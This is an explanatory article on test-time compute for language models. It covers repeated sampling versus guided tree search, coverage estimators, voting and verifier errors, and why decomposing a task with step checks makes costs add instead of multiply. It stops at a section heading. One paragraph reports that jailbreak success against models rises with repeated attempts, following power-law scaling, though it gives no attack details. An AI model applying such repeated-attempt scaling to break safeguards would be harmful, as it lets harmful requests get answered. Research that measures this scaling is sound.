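# Guided Search and Repeated Sampling at Test Time: When Decomposition Wins and How to Count Inference Calls

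## Two ways to spend computation on one question

Test-time compute is the computation a trained language model uses to answer a question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, includes under this term longer chains of reasoning, several candidate answers to the same question, search over partial answers, and checking or ranking the outputs.

Someone with a hard question and a fixed computation budget has two broad options. In independent sampling, they ask the model the same question many times and pick one of the answers, and no attempt influences any other. In guided search, they use something learned along the way (a check on a step, a score, a document or a hint) to decide where the next request goes. The unit of computation in both cases is the inference call, which is one request to a model to generate text, retrieve a document, score an attempt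 or judge it. Calls can differ greatly in length and price.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software samples the next token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Sampling a different token early on can lead to a very different answer.

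Temperature and top-p control the draw. The software divides the scores by the temperature before the softmax. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At zero the software takes the top token every time. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. With p at 0.85, the example keeps two tokens at a temperature of 1. If the temperature is raised to 2 before top-p is applied, it keeps all three, so the order of the two operations matters.

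Repeated sampling depends on this randomness, because at temperature zero all thirty attempts would be the same, apart from the effects of small numerical differences in the hardware. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how temperature affects success. They typically drew 1,500 attempts per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four fairly small open-weight models on questions in coding, mathematics and social reasoning. On nearly every question, success followed one of two curves. Either the model was right at zero and got steadily worse as the temperature rose, or it was wrong at zero, improved up to a single peak and then got worse as its output approached nonsense.

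The best temperature varies by question. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, report that a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved one competition problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. Across four Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, spreading attempts over many temperatures raised the share of questions solved by 7.3 percentage points over using a single temperature. The mixed-temperature runs had about twelve times as many attempts, but in the one case where they raised the single-temperature runs to 13,312 attempts, the extra attempts solved nothing new. Orly and colleagues found a smaller benefit. The best possible mixture beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts, and most of that advantage disappeared once they tuned the single temperature to the number of attempts.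 A sampling baseline with an untuned temperature is therefore somewhat weaker than it could be, so a paper that reports search beating such a baseline may overstate the benefit of search.

Users of commercial models often cannot change the sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting temperature or top-p on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error, and Anthropic tells developers to leave both out on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and gpt-5.2 accept only a temperature of 1.0, according to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). A higher temperature also does not guarantee variety, and statistically independent attempts can still be very similar. When *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) varied both settings, top-p had no consistent effect on how alike the stories were, and temperature made an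 appreciable difference for only one of the models.

### A tree of beginnings

The Game of 24 makes a convenient example. A player gets four numbers and has to reach 24 by arithmetic, using each number exactly once. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, used it to test an early guided search, and one of their puzzles has the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. A solution takes three moves:

- 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10
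- 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6
- 4 × 6 = 24

Other routes exist, but each needs three good choices in a row. Depth (d) is the number of steps or ideas that must all be correct to get the right answer, so this puzzle has a depth of three.

A model's possible replies to this puzzle form a tree. The prompt is the root, each internal node is a partial reply that could continue in many ways, and each leaf is a finished answer. One branch starts with 13 − 9 = 4. Another starts with 4 + 9 = 13 and cannot succeed, because no arithmetic on 10, 13 and 13 gives 24, although the model can still write two more well-formed equations after that opening.

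Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, sort the methods into three regimes according to where on this tree the extra computation goes. (*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) divides the field in the same way.)

Single-trajectory sequential scaling extends or revises one answer at a time. The long reasoning that current models write before they answer is an example. The method is simple to implement, but an attempt that opens with 4 + 9 = 13 can recover only if the model revises what it has already written. Yao and colleagues tried a version of this with GPT-4, letting it revise a wrong answer up to ten times. GPT-4 solved only 27% of their puzzles, even though the program told it each time that its equation was wrong.

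Leaf-level scaling produces a set of finished answers, then selects one by a rule such as a vote. The attempts do not affect one another until all are complete. The method never discards a promising attempt early, but it spends as much computation on a hopeless attempt as on a good one.

Prefix-level scaling scores unfinished answers to decide which ones to extend, so it can abandon 4 + 9 = 13 after one move. But if the search drops every beginning that leads to a right answer, further computation cannot recover one. Leaf-level sampling cannot make this mistake. Hariri and colleagues call a partial check sound if it rejects only beginnings from which no right answer can follow. A rule of arithmetic can be sound in this sense, but learned scores generally are not.

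Many systems mix the two approaches, for instance by searching over the beginnings of answers and then voting on the finished ones. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) describes them all in one model, in which a program may resume writing from any partial answer it has already seen. A single chain of reasoning never goes back, independent sampling goes back only to the start, and tree search goes back to intermediate points.

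Independent sampling is thus the simplest form of the leaf-level regime. Guided search includes the prefix-level methods and any series of revisions in which feedback determines what the next call does. Both can use long reasoning inside a single call, which lengthens each call and is meant to improve it.

### Thirty calls on one puzzle

Suppose the budget for 4, 9, 10 and 13 is thirty inference calls. Independent sampling uses them to write thirty complete attempts of three equations each, ninety equations in all. A calculator checks every attempt, and one correct attempt is enough. No attempt can build on an earlier one. If the twelfth opens with 13 − 9 = 4 and then makes a mistake, the thirteenth still starts from the four original numbers.

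That waste can be large. Yao and colleagues examined GPT-4's step-by-step attempts at a hundred relatively hard puzzles and found that around 60% had already failed at the first equation. At that rate, about eighteen of the thirty calls would be spent on answers that could no longer be correct after the first equation.

Guided search begins with decomposition, which means splitting the task into steps that the model attempts in separate calls. In the procedure that Yao and colleagues used, one call proposes several possible next moves from a position. Further calls judge whether each resulting position can still reach 24, with "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" as the verdicts. The program keeps the best positions and repeats. With smaller numbers than theirs, thirty calls could go like this:

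| Stage | Calls that write | Calls that judge | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 1, listing eight moves | 8 | the two best positions |
| Second move | 2, listing four moves each | 8 | the two best positions |
| Third move | 2, listing four moves each | 8 | the best result |
| Final answer | 1 | 0 | one written solution |

Of the search's thirty calls, 24 write no part of the solution. The search considers 24 moves, while sampling writes ninety, and it produces one answer instead of thirty. But once the search has kept 13 − 9 = 4, it never has to find that move again, and the remaining calls start from there.

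The search then depends on how well the model judges each step, especially in the first round, where it has to recognize that 4, 4 and 10 can lead to a solution and that 10, 13 and 13 cannot. This judgment is a step check, a signal about whether a step is right that comes before the task is finished. To reduce the risk of error, Yao and colleagues asked for each judgment three times, which would bring the search in the table to 78 calls.

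Their results favoured guidance by a wide margin. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles in a single step-by-step attempt and 74% with a tree search that kept five positions at each stage. Sampling a hundred attempts per puzzle reached 49%, counting a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. The 4% figure dates from 2023, and newer models have scored much higher. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) used its own easier and harder sets of these puzzles to test models that reason at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76%, OpenAI's o3 54% and DeepSeek R1 47%. The search procedures have improved too. Azarmehr and colleagues' method keeps only the best position and redraws from it until it finds a better one. They report 81% against 74% for the older tree search, with about a fifth fewer tokens, but the 81% is the better of two runs.

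### Finding an answer and recognising it

The 49% for a hundred attempts is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of n attempts is correct. Papers also write this as pass@n. Someone who already knows the right answers can compute it, but a user who doesn't know them must still choose which attempt to return. This choice is called selection, and it requires a verifier, which is anything that judges an attempt or a step, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a trained model or a simple vote.

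For the Game of 24 the distinction hardly matters, because a calculator can check a solution immediately. Formal proofs and code with good tests are similar. Elsewhere, a model's ability to produce a correct answer can far exceed the ability to identify it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct word problems from a standard mathematics benchmark. As the number of attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of answers chosen by a vote or a trained scoring model rose, at best, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

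Newer reasoning models start from a much higher level, but a gap remains between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answer. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 attempts at each of 120 competition mathematics questions from 20 model configurations. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had the highest single-attempt accuracy, 75.56%, and its coverage over all 80 attempts was 91.67%. Voting reached 78.33%. When the selected answer was instead the attempt whose tokens the model had given the highest average probability, accuracy fell to 65.83% as attempts accumulated, because there were also more confident wrong answers to choose from.

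Better selection could still improve the results of frontier models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agent tasks, the coverage of five attempts exceeds the success rate of one by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1. It is less clear whether a model can gain those points by judging its own work. In the paper's experiments, two much smaller models generated 128 attempts per problem and then scored them repeatedly. Repeated scoring corrected errors that arose because the verdict on a pair of attempts changed from one judgement to the next. It was much less effective when a model consistently preferred a particular wrong answer to a right one, and even the best method's accuracy averaged 14.3 points below coverage.

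Coverage can be misleading, since a model can reach the correct final answer by luck. Wu and colleagues used competition problems whose answers are whole numbers. When they increased the number of attempts from 1,024 to 13,312, Qwen3-4B began to produce correct answers to problems it had never solved before, but another model, gpt-5, reviewed the reasoning and found the new solutions invalid.

Recognizing a correct attempt also uses calls. Judging N attempts M times each takes M × N calls, as Buvanesh and colleagues note, so without a calculator the thirty-call budget might cover fifteen attempts and one verdict on each. Guided search uses calls for verdicts throughout, and a wrong verdict on the beginning of an attempt affects every later call, whereas a wrong verdict on finished attempts affects only the final choice.

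Whether guided search beats repeated sampling must depend on how many steps have to go right, how often the model gets each one right unaided, and how reliably partial solutions can be judged.

Two methods that make the same number of calls may not use the same amount of computation, since thirty calls that each write a full solution may differ in size from thirty that mostly return a verdict. Yao and colleagues compared their methods by the number of positions visited, which leaves out the judging calls. For *MOOSE-Star*, a system that assembles scientific hypotheses from ideas in earlier papers, Yang and Bing (2026) count both the calls that retrieve an idea and the calls that work it in. They then compare that total with sampling, which they count as one call per complete hypothesis, however long the hypothesis is.

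## What independent samples buy and where the returns flatten

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a particular question correctly on any one attempt. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is correct, which is the coverage for that question, is therefore:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
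|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 63.4% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

While n is much smaller than 1/p, doubling the attempts nearly doubles the coverage. Coverage is about 63% at n = 1/p and about 95% at n = 3/p, so further attempts add little. Thirty attempts are enough to reach 95% when p is 10%, but about 30,000 are needed when p is 0.01%. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

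The value of p depends on the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for marking answers. It also tends to be lower for problems that need more correct steps.

### Estimating coverage from a pool of attempts

Measuring pass@n by drawing n attempts per problem and counting the problems with at least one success gives a noisy estimate. With 100 attempts, a problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt counts as solved in about 63% of runs.

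Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reduced this noise by drawing a larger pool of N attempts and using all of them. If c of the N are correct, one can work out what share of all possible sets of n attempts from the pool would contain no correct one. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the estimate for the problem:

pass@n = 1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n)

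Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Putting the observed success rate, c/N, into the coverage formula underestimates coverage on average. Suppose p is 1% and researchers draw 200 attempts. Over many repetitions, this method's estimate of pass@100 averages about 55%, while Chen and colleagues' estimator averages the true 63.4%. The bias arises because coverage rises more slowly as p increases, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

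Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early code-writing model, on 164 programming problems, drawing 200 samples for each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. The best temperature also changed with the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100.

### Why progress on a whole benchmark is slow

In 2024, Brown and colleagues extended such measurements to 10,000 attempts per problem on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming, and to 250 attempts per software issue on SWE-bench Lite. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Very weak models gained the most in relative terms. With 10,000 attempts, Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57% on the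 MATH benchmark, and Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming problems. But no Pythia model solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

Coverage often grew by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in attempts. That is surprising, because the coverage formula gives an abrupt rise for a single problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, most of the gain comes between the first attempt and the thirtieth.

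The explanation is that a benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty. Imagine one with equal numbers of problems at p = 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%:

| Attempts | Coverage of the imaginary benchmark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 18.9% |
| 100 | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | 68.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.8% |

Each group of problems goes from mostly unsolved to mostly solved quite suddenly, but at a different number of attempts. The average therefore rises steadily, and each step takes ten times as many attempts as the last.

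Real benchmarks show the same effect. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which succeeds on 27% of its attempts at MATH problems, on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts per problem would give 96% coverage. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows when this slow growth follows a power law, meaning that the failure rate shrinks in proportion to n^(−b) for some constant b. The paper uses the negative logarithm of coverage, which nearly equals the failure rate when failures are rare. Under mild conditions, the power law holds if and only if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. The number of very hard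 problems therefore determines how fast the failure rate falls. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b is 1 and the failure rate after n attempts is 1/(n + 1).

Both halves of the explanation held up on data from mathematics problems and from jailbreaking, where an attacker repeatedly tries to make a model answer harmful requests. On each problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged across problems or prompts, it followed a power law, except in attacks on Llama 3 8B, where it fell faster than any power law. This exception also supports the theory, since that model had no prompts that were extremely hard to break.

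*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) draws each problem's failure probability from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts n is large, coverage is approximately A × (1 − c × n^(−b)), where A is the maximum coverage and c is a constant. When the model is fitted to Brown and colleagues' curves, b is typically about 0.35. At that rate, halving the gap between coverage and A takes about seven times as many attempts, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 720 times as many.

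Levi could also fit the curves by assuming that successive attempts become less and less independent. The shape of a coverage curve is therefore not enough to tell which explanation is right, but Schaeffer and colleagues' exponential curves for individual problems support the explanation that problems vary in difficulty.

### Plateaus and forecasts

If the model can never solve some of the problems, coverage levels off below 100%. Adding a fifth group with p = 0 to the imaginary benchmark would cap its coverage at 80%.

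It is hard to tell an impossible problem from a very hard one. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reports that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of the 140 programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. For any one of those problems, a success rate as high as 0.03% would still produce 10,000 straight failures about one time in twenty. Errors in the benchmark can also cause a plateau. Brown and colleagues found only one school mathematics problem on which the same model never matched the answer key, and the key was wrong.

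Forecasting coverage at larger n is therefore risky. Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting a distribution to the measured success rates and using it to make the prediction. On artificial data, this estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the coverage curve. But Singh and Singh prove that N attempts per problem generally cannot determine coverage beyond N without an assumption about the very hard problems. They construct two sets of problem difficulties that give identical results at 64 attempts, after which the failure rate falls as 1/(n + 1) in one and exponentially in the other. In four cases from Brown and colleagues' data, the results of 16 attempts per problem left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by factors ranging from 1.5 to more than 2,600. Testing more problems does not remove this uncertainty, but making more attempts at each one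 reduces it.

### Results for newer models

Hariri and colleagues have released 1,403,520 attempts by open-weight reasoning models. Across the 20 model configurations in their competition mathematics tests, median coverage rose from 56.49% with one attempt to 82.08% with 80. The median share of questions answered correctly on all 80 attempts was only 15.00%, so most questions were solved on some attempts but not all.

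They also ran gpt-oss-20b, at its high reasoning setting, 80 times on each of 3,600 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA. On average, 45.03% of its attempts were correct, and coverage reached 81.94%. The test is multiple-choice, usually with about ten options, so lucky guesses probably account for some of that coverage. Even so, the model never answered 650 of the questions correctly. Eighty random guesses among ten options would almost always include the right one, so the model must have strongly favoured wrong answers on these questions.

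The Terminal-Bench 4 results in the previous section show that a few extra attempts still help the strongest commercial models, but those results cover at most five attempts.

### Attempts that repeat one another

A hundred attempts may contain far fewer than a hundred different approaches. If 95% of a model's attempts at a problem use the same flawed approach, only about five in a hundred try anything else. The coverage formula still holds because the attempts are independent, but p is at most 5%.

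Training can make this worse. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often leave a model with few strategies and, on some prompts, a tiny chance of choosing one that works. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) measured duplicate answers across eight attempts at each of 100 mathematics problems. The rate was 58.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B at low temperature and 83.3% after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Some of this repetition is harmless, since a model that is always right also repeats itself. But the trained model's advantage over the original shrank with more attempts, which suggests it had lost some useful variety.

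*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives a formula for the effective number of attempts, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two attempts at the same problem. With ρ at 0.1, a thousand attempts count as fewer than ten. The formula describes how precisely the attempts measure average accuracy, and a thousand attempts at one problem reveal little about the others. Coverage can keep rising beyond ten attempts, as long as there are unsolved problems with p above zero.

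Repeated sampling works better when the samples deliberately vary in approach. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), three small models solved mathematics problems by following different plans. Among solution sets of equal size, those with more approaches had higher coverage, and both voting and selection by score worked better on them. Hints can also add variety, as in *GuidedSampling* (2025).

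Mixing models has limited benefit because they tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculates that adding Gemma-7B to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH would gain about 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6. Even with 175 systems submitted by different teams, 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified remained unsolved.

### From a correct attempt to a correct answer

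A proof checker turns coverage directly into accuracy, but software tests are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results on the same code. For 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct. Accepting a bad solution does more damage than rejecting a good one, because the search may stop at the bad solution, while a wrong rejection usually just means that more attempts are needed.

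Without a checker, the simplest way to choose an answer is to take a vote. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With 20 attempts, coverage is 99.9%, but adding attempts makes the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer, so a large vote does worse than a single attempt. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that, in general, coverage depends only on the total probability of being correct, while a vote also depends on how the wrong answers are divided. Bay and Yearick show that, over a whole benchmark, voting accuracy levels off at the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct.

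*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) gives an extreme example from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Of 200 solutions to one problem by Gemini 1.5 Pro, 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601, so a majority vote would choose 1. When the model repeatedly judged each solution, the correct one averaged a score of 98%, and the next best answer got 76%.

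Their method selects the solution with the highest average score and compares close candidates in pairs. It beat voting on all four benchmarks (the table counts questions answered correctly):

| Benchmark | One attempt | Vote among 200 | Self-judging of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

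These are single runs, and the AIME result rests on 15 questions. Judging each solution 50 times also took 10,000 calls per question, compared with 200 for writing the solutions. Using those calls for a larger vote would probably not have closed the gap, though, since a vote among 10,000 AIME attempts was no more accurate than one among 50.

Zhao and colleagues found that a judge chose more accurately when it had more attempts to consider, even among questions where at least one attempt was right. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also well argued, and therefore easier to recognise.

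More verdicts do not always help. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 questions and found that a third of them fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict changed final accuracy on MATH-500 by no more than 0.3 points, but raised it by as much as 4.8 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Hariri and colleagues also tried a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the judge. It scored 80 attempts at each of 186 recent competition problems without seeing the answers. For its own attempts, coverage was 94.62% and the accuracy of the selected answers was 86.56%, compared with 93.55% and 81.72% for gpt-oss-20b at high effort.

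### The ceiling set by false positives

Iyengar gives a formula for what happens when a verifier makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the program returns one of the accepted answers at random. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance that the returned answer is correct cannot exceed:

p / (p + f × (1 − p))

With f at 5%, the ceiling is 69% for a question with p at 10%, 17% for one with p at 1%, and 0.2% for one with p at 0.01%. Ten thousand attempts at that last question have a 63% chance of including a correct answer, but the verifier will also accept about 500 wrong ones. The questions that benefit most from heavy sampling therefore need the most accurate verifier.

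In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on programming problems. They used the ordinary tests of two benchmarks to select programs, then checked those programs with much more thorough tests. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the ordinary tests and fail the thorough ones. For some of those models, even the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, a gap that no amount of resampling could have closed. An evaluation that uses the same tests to select and grade programs, as Brown and colleagues' coding experiments did, would miss this problem.

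Iyengar's measurements are consistent with this, even though stronger models' wrong programs passed the ordinary tests more often. The pass rate was 31% for wrong programs from GPT-4o and 1.5% for those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. But stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. If a model is right 90% of the time and its wrong programs pass at GPT-4o's rate, about 97% of its accepted programs would be correct. For a model that is right 10% of the time and has Vicuna-7B's rate, only 88% would be.

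Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. They gave one point for a correct program, subtracted between zero and eight points for a wrong one that passed the tests, and subtracted nothing for computation. The best number of attempts was often below ten, because problems that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be harder, and a program that finally passes is more likely to be a false positive. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a correct one, the best number for some weak models was zero.

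## How required steps multiply the cost of sampling, and when splitting the task adds instead

The coverage formula describes an attempt by a single number, p. When a problem needs several steps to go right, p is itself a product. Suppose the model gets the first step right with probability p1, the second with probability p2 once the first is right, and so on up to step d. A complete attempt succeeds only if every step is right, so:

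p = p1 × p2 × … × pd

An event with probability p takes 1/p tries, on average, to happen for the first time. Independent sampling therefore needs, on average:

attempts = 1/p1 × 1/p2 × … × 1/pd

Now suppose that the procedure has a perfect step check. It keeps a right step and asks again for a wrong one. The first step takes 1/p1 calls on average, the second takes 1/p2, and the total is a sum:

calls = 1/p1 + 1/p2 + … + 1/pd

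With three steps and a 10% chance of success at each, sampling needs 1,000 calls on average and the step-by-step procedure needs 30, not counting the checks. With exactly 30 calls, sampling has a 3% chance of success and the step-by-step procedure has 59%. To reach a 95% chance, sampling needs 2,995 calls and the step-by-step procedure needs 61.

Simon (1962) illustrated this argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone who tries combinations blindly would need fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the same person can set the dials one at a time in about 500 tries.

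Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result for text generators in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. In their simplest case, a model writes a string of d zeros and ones at random, one symbol per call, and only the string of all zeros is correct. Generating whole strings until one is right takes 2^d × d calls on average. A perfect check after each symbol reduces the average to 2d. For twenty symbols, this is a reduction from about 21 million calls to 40.

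### Easy steps and hard steps

How much the split saves depends on the chance of success at each step:

| Steps (d) | Chance per step | Whole attempts, on average | Calls for separate steps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 1,000 | 30 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 billion | 100 |
| 10 | 50% | 1,024 | 20 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 90% | about 37,600 | 111 |

When a task has only a few easy steps, splitting it increases the number of calls. Each call is shorter, but the model has to reread the question and the earlier steps each time.

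A task with only one hard step also gains little from splitting. If three steps have success rates of 90%, 90% and 1%, sampling needs 123 attempts on average and the step-by-step procedure needs 102 calls, because the 1% step causes nearly all the failures in both. Splitting saves much more when a task has at least two hard steps, because sampling has to get them all right in the same attempt.

### Splitting without a check

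Splitting the task into separate calls does not reduce the total work by itself. Suppose the model writes each of the three steps in its own call and passes the result on unchecked, and the procedure tests only the finished answer. All three steps are still right in only one pass in a thousand. Each pass now takes three calls, so the average rises from 1,000 calls to 3,000. The calls are shorter, but the model writes the same amount of text in total.

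Without a step check, a cleverer procedure may not help. Botta and colleagues construct a family of tasks where, for every procedure that lacks a step check, some task takes at least 2^(d−1) calls on average. The model in this construction contains a secret string and behaves differently only when the beginning matches that string exactly. A beginning with one wrong symbol looks the same as one with every symbol wrong, so the procedure can't use near misses to find the string.

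When the steps are independent and checking a finished answer takes little compute, sampling each step separately avoids part of the multiplication. Writing ten candidates for each of three steps takes thirty calls and gives 1,000 combinations to test. If each candidate has a 10% chance of being right, the right combination is among them 28% of the time, compared with 3% for thirty whole attempts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, with two independent subproblems that each have a 50% chance of success. Two attempts at the pair include one with both answers right 43.75% of the time, while two separate attempts at each subproblem produce right answers to both 56.25% of the time. However, the number of combinations to check still multiplies. A calculator can test 1,000 combinations quickly, but a model acting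 as judge would need 1,000 more calls.

### Usable splits and dead ends

Costs add instead of multiplying only if each call can also continue from what the earlier calls pass on. Liu and colleagues point out that a correct intermediate answer may leave out an assumption that a later step relies on. Passing on the full reasoning avoids this, but it may also pass on mistakes that checking only the answer would miss.

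Many problems seem to allow a compact handover. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, let two Qwen3 models see only the question and a window of their most recent text, less than 15% as long as the full reasoning. The models kept over 75% of their accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks. The loss of up to a quarter suggests that some problems required reasoning from before the window.

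The model must also have a reasonable chance of success at every step. If its chance at any step is zero, neither procedure ever finishes, and splitting the task into smaller pieces helps only if it makes that step easier.

Dead ends are harder to deal with because a check that tests only the arithmetic will accept them. In the Game of 24 example, it accepts the opening 4 + 9 = 13, which cannot lead to 24. Suppose half of the valid first steps and half of the valid second steps in a three-step task are dead ends. Only one pass in four can then reach the answer, so the search needs four passes on average, plus the calls it makes before abandoning each dead end. Each such step doubles the average number of passes, so nine of them raise it to 512, and the number of calls is multiplying again.

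Botta and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a stronger check that accepts a partial answer only if it can still lead to a right one. For the Game of 24, a short program can do this by trying every remaining move. For other problems, such a check can be as hard to build as a solver. One of their examples is the knapsack problem, where the task is to find numbers in a set that add up to a given total. If a program could always tell whether a partial choice can still reach the total, it could solve the whole problem by testing one number at a time, and computer scientists know of no fast method that always solves it.

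### Choosing the right ingredients and carrying out a plan

Simon's safe is hard to open because nobody knows the settings in advance. Some language model tasks are hard for the same reason, such as finding the ideas for a new hypothesis in Yang and Bing's MOOSE-Star. If a task needs d ingredients and each comes from N candidates, there are N^d combinations, but testing the ingredients one at a time takes at most d × N trials. With three ingredients and 1,000 candidates for each, that is a billion combinations against 3,000 trials. A random guess succeeds at each step with probability p = 1/N, so N^d is the same formula as before. A model with some knowledge of the subject has a higher p, but each further ingredient still multiplies the expected number of samples by 1/p.

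In Simon's other example, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, both know how to build a watch from 1,000 parts, but an unfinished assembly falls to pieces whenever the phone rings. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins them in tens, and then joins the results. If there is a 1% chance of a call while adding each part, Tempus finishes 44 watches in a million attempts, while Hora finishes about nine in ten of the groups he starts. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact count of the parts they handle gives nearly 2,000, which is still enough to ruin Tempus. Hora doesn't need a stable assembly after every part, because he can usually add ten in a row without interruption.

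For a model that follows a known plan, a slip has the same effect as the phone call. If the model slips with probability e at each step and never recovers, it completes d steps with probability (1 − e)^d. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to some level s:

d = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises that to 693 steps, so a small improvement in an already accurate model can greatly lengthen the tasks it can complete.

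Slips increase the number of attempts needed much more slowly than difficult choices do. Each step with a 1% chance of a slip multiplies the average number of attempts by about 1.01, while each choice with a 10% chance of being right multiplies it by ten. A plan of 100 steps with 1% slips needs 2.7 attempts on average, but a plan of 1,000 such steps needs about 23,000.

Sinha and colleagues measured slips separately by giving models both the plan and the knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to many common words. At every turn it got a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it had no room to reason before answering.

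Reasoning made a large difference. When a single turn required many additions, DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed at four steps, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, exceeded 2,100. If its errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it would make about one error in 3,000 steps.

### A step check that makes mistakes

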